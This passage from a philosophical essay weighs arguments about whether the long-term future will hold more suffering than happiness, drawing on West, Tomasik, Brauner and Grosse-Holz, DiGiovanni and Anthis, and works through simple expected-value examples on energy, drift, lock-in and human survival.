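The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether misery is the most efficient way to motivate a mind. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that it needn't be, because a mind could respond to differences between degrees of pleasure. Suppose one worker's mood falls from delight to mild contentment when she makes a mistake, and another's falls from contentment to agony. If both correct the mistake equally fast, competition gives employers no reason to prefer the second. But if agony makes people even slightly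 more careful, intense competition could favour workers who feel it.

### Do pain and pleasure cost the same?

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked whether a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Many people feel that the worst pains are much more intense than the best pleasures. If this is true of all possible minds, a small amount of deliberate cruelty could outweigh a great deal of kindness.

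Another explanation is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, by falling off a cliff or meeting a predator, but hardly anything can bring it an equally large gain so quickly. Extreme pain therefore had a use that extreme pleasure lacked. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that this pressure would not apply to designed minds. Without it, there is no obvious physical reason for pain to take fewer resources to produce than equally intense pleasure, and a reasonable starting guess is that both take the same amount.

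How much energy it takes to create happiness compared with misery remains a guess, and a lot depends on it. Suppose future people spend ten times as much energy creating happiness as creating misery. If both take the same energy per unit, there will be ten times as much happiness as misery. If misery takes a twentieth as much energy per unit, there will be twice as much misery as happiness. Even a perfect measurement of energy wouldn't settle the moral question of how many hours of bliss, if any, could make up for an hour of torture.

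### If people get what they aim for

The case for optimism about steering starts from the fact that few people want others to suffer. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West (2017) presents a version he learned from a friend. West had believed that the future would probably be bad, because factory farming had grown much faster than the human population. His friend replied that people are generally lazy, not evil, and keep chickens in sheds because it is the easiest way to get cheap meat. If growing meat without an animal becomes even easier, the same laziness will lead people to choose meat that doesn't require animals to suffer.

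West then argues more generally that people will cause suffering only where it saves effort, and that the most efficient way to do a job usually doesn't seem to require anything to suffer. A tractor pulls a plough better than a mule and feels nothing. People will also go to a little trouble to prevent suffering, and technology makes prevention easier. Some shoppers pay extra for eggs from hens that had more space, but no comparable group pays extra for worse treatment.

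That last observation is good evidence that buyers' intentions lean slightly towards kindness. West's other historical example is weaker. He suggests that industrialisation helped end American slavery by making it unnecessary for creating wealth in much of the country, but slave-grown cotton was booming in 1860. Competition can also reward effort that makes things worse. One reader objected to the word "lazy" because farmers went to considerable trouble to rebuild their sheds so that each hen had less room.

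The weakest step in the argument is the claim that efficient methods don't involve suffering. Another reader imagined someone who wants to play a character in a realistic historical world. The easiest way to create that world might be to fill it with conscious people, including the victims of its wars and plagues. Scientists might run similar worlds as experiments. The more useful consciousness is, the less we can rely on efficiency to remove suffering. If efficient machines aren't conscious, they won't suffer, but they won't be happy either.

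The number of suffering minds could also rise even as the proportion falls. Suppose that a tenth of all minds now suffer badly and that progress reduces this to one in ten thousand. If the number of minds meanwhile grows a millionfold, a thousand times as many will suffer badly. West's argument could still be right about the balance of happiness and suffering, which is what he claims to be discussing. But it is much less reassuring to someone who thinks that happiness elsewhere can't compensate the victims.

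### By-products, conflict and threats

If people steer the future and suffering persists, its victims will mostly be beings whose welfare the people in charge overlook or value less than something else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish powerful agents from powerless "tools", such as farmed animals or digital minds created to perform a task. The powerful can look after themselves, but tools might outnumber them many times over. Even a little concern could help the tools a lot if a kinder design required almost no sacrifice. Factory farming is a warning, because people have often withheld that concern when showing it was only slightly inconvenient.

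Some harm could even come from good intentions. People who love nature might seed other planets with plants and animals as a gift to the universe, although most of the animals would die soon after birth. A conservationist who also thinks that suffering is bad might change her mind after reflection, but this would prevent the suffering only if it happened before the ships left.

Conflict is different because the harm can be deliberate even if nobody enjoys it. If someone carried out a threat to torture minds that a rival cared about, the victims would belong to neither side. Suppose one such threat in 200 is carried out, causing 1,000 units of suffering. Each threat then causes 5 units on average, although almost all end without harm.

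Nobody would have a reason to threaten a rival who reliably ignored threats. But a threatener might not believe that a rival would ignore them until he had tested it, and the people who care most about the potential victims would find it hardest to ignore a threat. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that rival AI systems might also plan for war by simulating a very large number of possible battles, perhaps in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to suffer.

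### Would ending competition end suffering?

A single world authority would have no rivals to threaten or fight. Tomasik would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he thinks suffering would probably continue. People without competition could still recreate Earth's evolutionary past out of curiosity, with all the pain it contained. Their machines might still learn through something like pain, although there would be less pressure to make them learn as fast as possible. The outcome would depend on the authority's goals. An authority that wanted to fill the galaxy with life could cause more suffering than several rivals that were too busy competing to try.

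He estimates a 70 per cent chance that if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. This figure leaves out happiness, so it is not an estimate of whether the future would be bad overall.

The main hope that space colonization would reduce suffering rests on what David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", which would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found any such animals and that, if they exist, they may be more like bacteria than deer. Environmentalists might also insist on leaving them alone. We do know that life from Earth can suffer, and the planets that could support it probably outnumber those that already have life. Still, he doubts that transplanted wildlife would be the largest problem, because making a planet habitable would take thousands of years and he expects digital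 minds, which don't need habitable planets, to arrive much sooner.

Tomasik's strongest argument is about energy. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilisation captured all of the Sun's light and used it for computing, and each unit of energy involved only a millionth as much suffering as it does on Earth now, there would still be about 2,000 times as much suffering in total. The argument would fail if the computing involved no suffering, and a civilisation able to build such machines might know how to ensure this. Tomasik's 70 per cent estimate mostly reflects his doubt that it would make the effort. He gives no calculation behind the estimate, so it is best read as a summary of his judgement.

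### Drift and lock-in

Drift and lock-in mainly widen the range of possible outcomes. Neither has a built-in tendency to cause suffering or prevent it. Under drift, anyone could become a victim, because a society might, for no particular reason, stop protecting the groups it protects now. Under lock-in, the victims would be those who lacked protection when the arrangement became permanent, and everyone later born or built into the same position.

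A wider range of outcomes can increase the average amount of suffering even if good and bad changes are equally likely. Suppose that in each century, random changes in values are as likely to double the suffering of powerless beings as to halve it. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so average suffering grows by 25 per cent a century. After ten centuries, the typical outcome is no change, but the average is about nine times the starting amount, because suffering can't fall below zero but can rise far above where it started. If random changes added and subtracted equal amounts instead, the average would stay the same.

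The average can then depend almost entirely on a rare disaster. Suppose that competition would certainly lead to a future with 5 units of suffering. An early accident would instead give a 99 per cent chance of 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The accident leads to less suffering 99 times out of 100, yet its average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

This average is more than twice the certain 5, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the 1 per cent chance of disaster. If that chance were 0.4 per cent, the two averages would be about equal. No one can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so a careful person could rank the two futures either way.

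Drift and lock-in can have the same expected suffering but carry different risks. Using the same numbers, imagine a civilisation that keeps drifting and spends 99 per cent of its time with 1 unit of suffering per century and 1 per cent with 1,000. Over a long enough history, it will almost certainly pass through the terrible state many times and average about 11 units per century. If one of these states is instead locked in at random with the same chances, the expected amount is still about 11, but the terrible state has a 99 per cent chance of never occurring and a 1 per cent chance of never ending. People who want the best odds of a nearly painless future should therefore prefer lock-in, while those who most fear endless misery should prefer drift. Drift also leaves open the possibility that someone might learn how to end the bad periods sooner.

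Happiness can vary just as widely. If the accident also gave a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units of happiness, a person who weighed happiness and suffering equally would no longer have a reason to avoid it. People who give extra weight to extreme suffering have the most reason to avoid a wide range of outcomes.

### Is it good in expectation for humanity to survive?

These considerations affect how much effort to put into preventing human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that on most moral views, survival is good in expectation. They first extrapolate from the present, but find that this settles very little. In their model, settling space is good if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Few people have a firm opinion on which rule to use, yet the two give very different weights.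 A person has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, and so counts as much as about 86,000 bees under the first rule and about 290 under the second.

The essay's main argument is more abstract and depends on what future agents will want. In its terms, agents have parallel preferences if they value what we would value after careful reflection, orthogonal preferences if they care about things we consider neutral, and anti-parallel preferences if they value exactly what we think is bad. There are so many possible goals that an exact reversal of ours is very unlikely. Powerful agents can therefore be expected to deliberately create much more of what we value than of what we hate.

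This is a good argument about intentions, but most of the suffering that people cause today is unintended. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that agents with orthogonal preferences could do terrible harm as a side effect. They answer that a mind built for happiness would produce far more happiness per unit of energy than a mind built for work would produce suffering. The happiness created by a few agents who built such minds could then outweigh the suffering caused by many indifferent ones. This assumes that happiness can outweigh suffering and that someone will want to build those minds in large numbers, which hardly anyone now does.

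Keeping humanity's options open is a popular but weak reason for wanting it to survive. Future people could decide not to settle space if they learned it would be bad, but callous or cruel people would go ahead anyway. Only wise and well-coordinated people would decide against it, and they would probably have settled space fairly well. In the essay's model, where the value of the future ranges from about −0.9 to 0.9, this option adds only 0.07.

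The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021, partly on ethical grounds, that the expected value of survival is not reliably positive. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a perfect world is worse than one with a vast number of people in constant agony, as long as the second world also has enough lives that are barely worth living. Philosophers call this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and DiGiovanni thinks it is a strong reason to doubt that happiness can cancel extreme suffering. Opponents can reply that his preferred views have ugly implications too. On the strictest of them, it would be wrong to create an otherwise perfect world if a single child were tortured in it, an implication that many people would accept and many others would reject.

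DiGiovanni also disputes the forecasts. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand. Any civilisation that lasts will probably have inherited a strong preference for life and growth, which may bias its reflection even if its people reflect more than we do. He also thinks that value being as fragile as Yudkowsky claims would be a reason for less optimism, because a good future would need many things at once, whereas pain is bad on its own. In estimating the danger to wildlife, he counts even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wild animals to a million planets like Earth as equivalent, on average, to filling one more Earth with them.

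The two sides also disagree about what would happen if humans disappeared. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species or an alien civilisation might settle space instead, probably with values further from ours. This should make even a pessimist more favourable to human survival. According to DiGiovanni, if human settlement would be bad, and settlement by others would be *x* times as bad and has probability *p*, human survival is the lesser evil only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*.

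In an example from Tomasik's essay, humans who kept their values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and aliens would cause 1. Human settlement is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 per cent. But suppose there is also an even chance that humans lose control to a rogue AI, or to competition that erodes their values, and that either would cause as much suffering as the aliens. Human settlement then causes 0.75 units on average, so it is better only if the chance of aliens is above 75 per cent. Nobody has enough evidence about aliens to know whether the chance is that high.

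### Does any of this support a confident answer?

Jacy Reese Anthis's 2022 survey, the broadest attempt to compare the arguments, lists six for a good future, six for a bad one, and eleven that could go either way. Many of the same facts appear on both sides. Evolution produced kindness as well as pain. Beings who can suffer might be able to protect themselves, as most human adults can, or have no power at all, like farmed fish. Factory farming could show that the worst harms are accidental and that people would prefer to avoid them, or that people knowingly continue the harm.

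Anthis scored the strength of each argument and combined the scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, and weakly positive 30 per cent. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages depend on one person's scores, so they are not probabilities that the future will be bad. The arguments also overlap, so adding them up may count the same evidence twice. The exercise supports reasonable doubt about the optimistic answer better than it supports the pessimistic answer.

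Some of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing the chance that the future is bad with its expected value. One reader of West's essay thought that the future would probably be alien to human values. West answered that the expected value could still be positive, because futures shaped by human-like values would be good. The reader replied that he had meant the chance of a bad future. If there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance of an alien future, and alien futures are as likely to be bad as good, the chance of a bad future is at least 40 per cent. He granted that the expected value was plausibly positive by many people's values, though not by his own. If futures with human-like values are worth 10 and alien futures average 0, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If alien futures average −3, it is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. Nobody knows how bad an average alien future would be, and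 whether the expected value is positive depends on that.

None of these arguments justifies much confidence about whether the future will be good or bad overall. The pessimistic case is stronger on the narrower question of whether total suffering will grow, since a civilisation that spreads through space could contain vastly more minds. Even this case assumes that those minds could suffer and that the civilisation would not take care to prevent it.

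The people who doubt that survival is good don't conclude that anyone should try to cause extinction. DiGiovanni argues against it, partly because other people's values deserve cooperation and partly because a failed attempt could leave a more violent world. Tomasik proposes a bargain in which people who fear the suffering that space settlement might cause would support it, and those who want to settle space would agree to safeguards, such as leaving wild animals behind and not running simulations whose inhabitants suffer.
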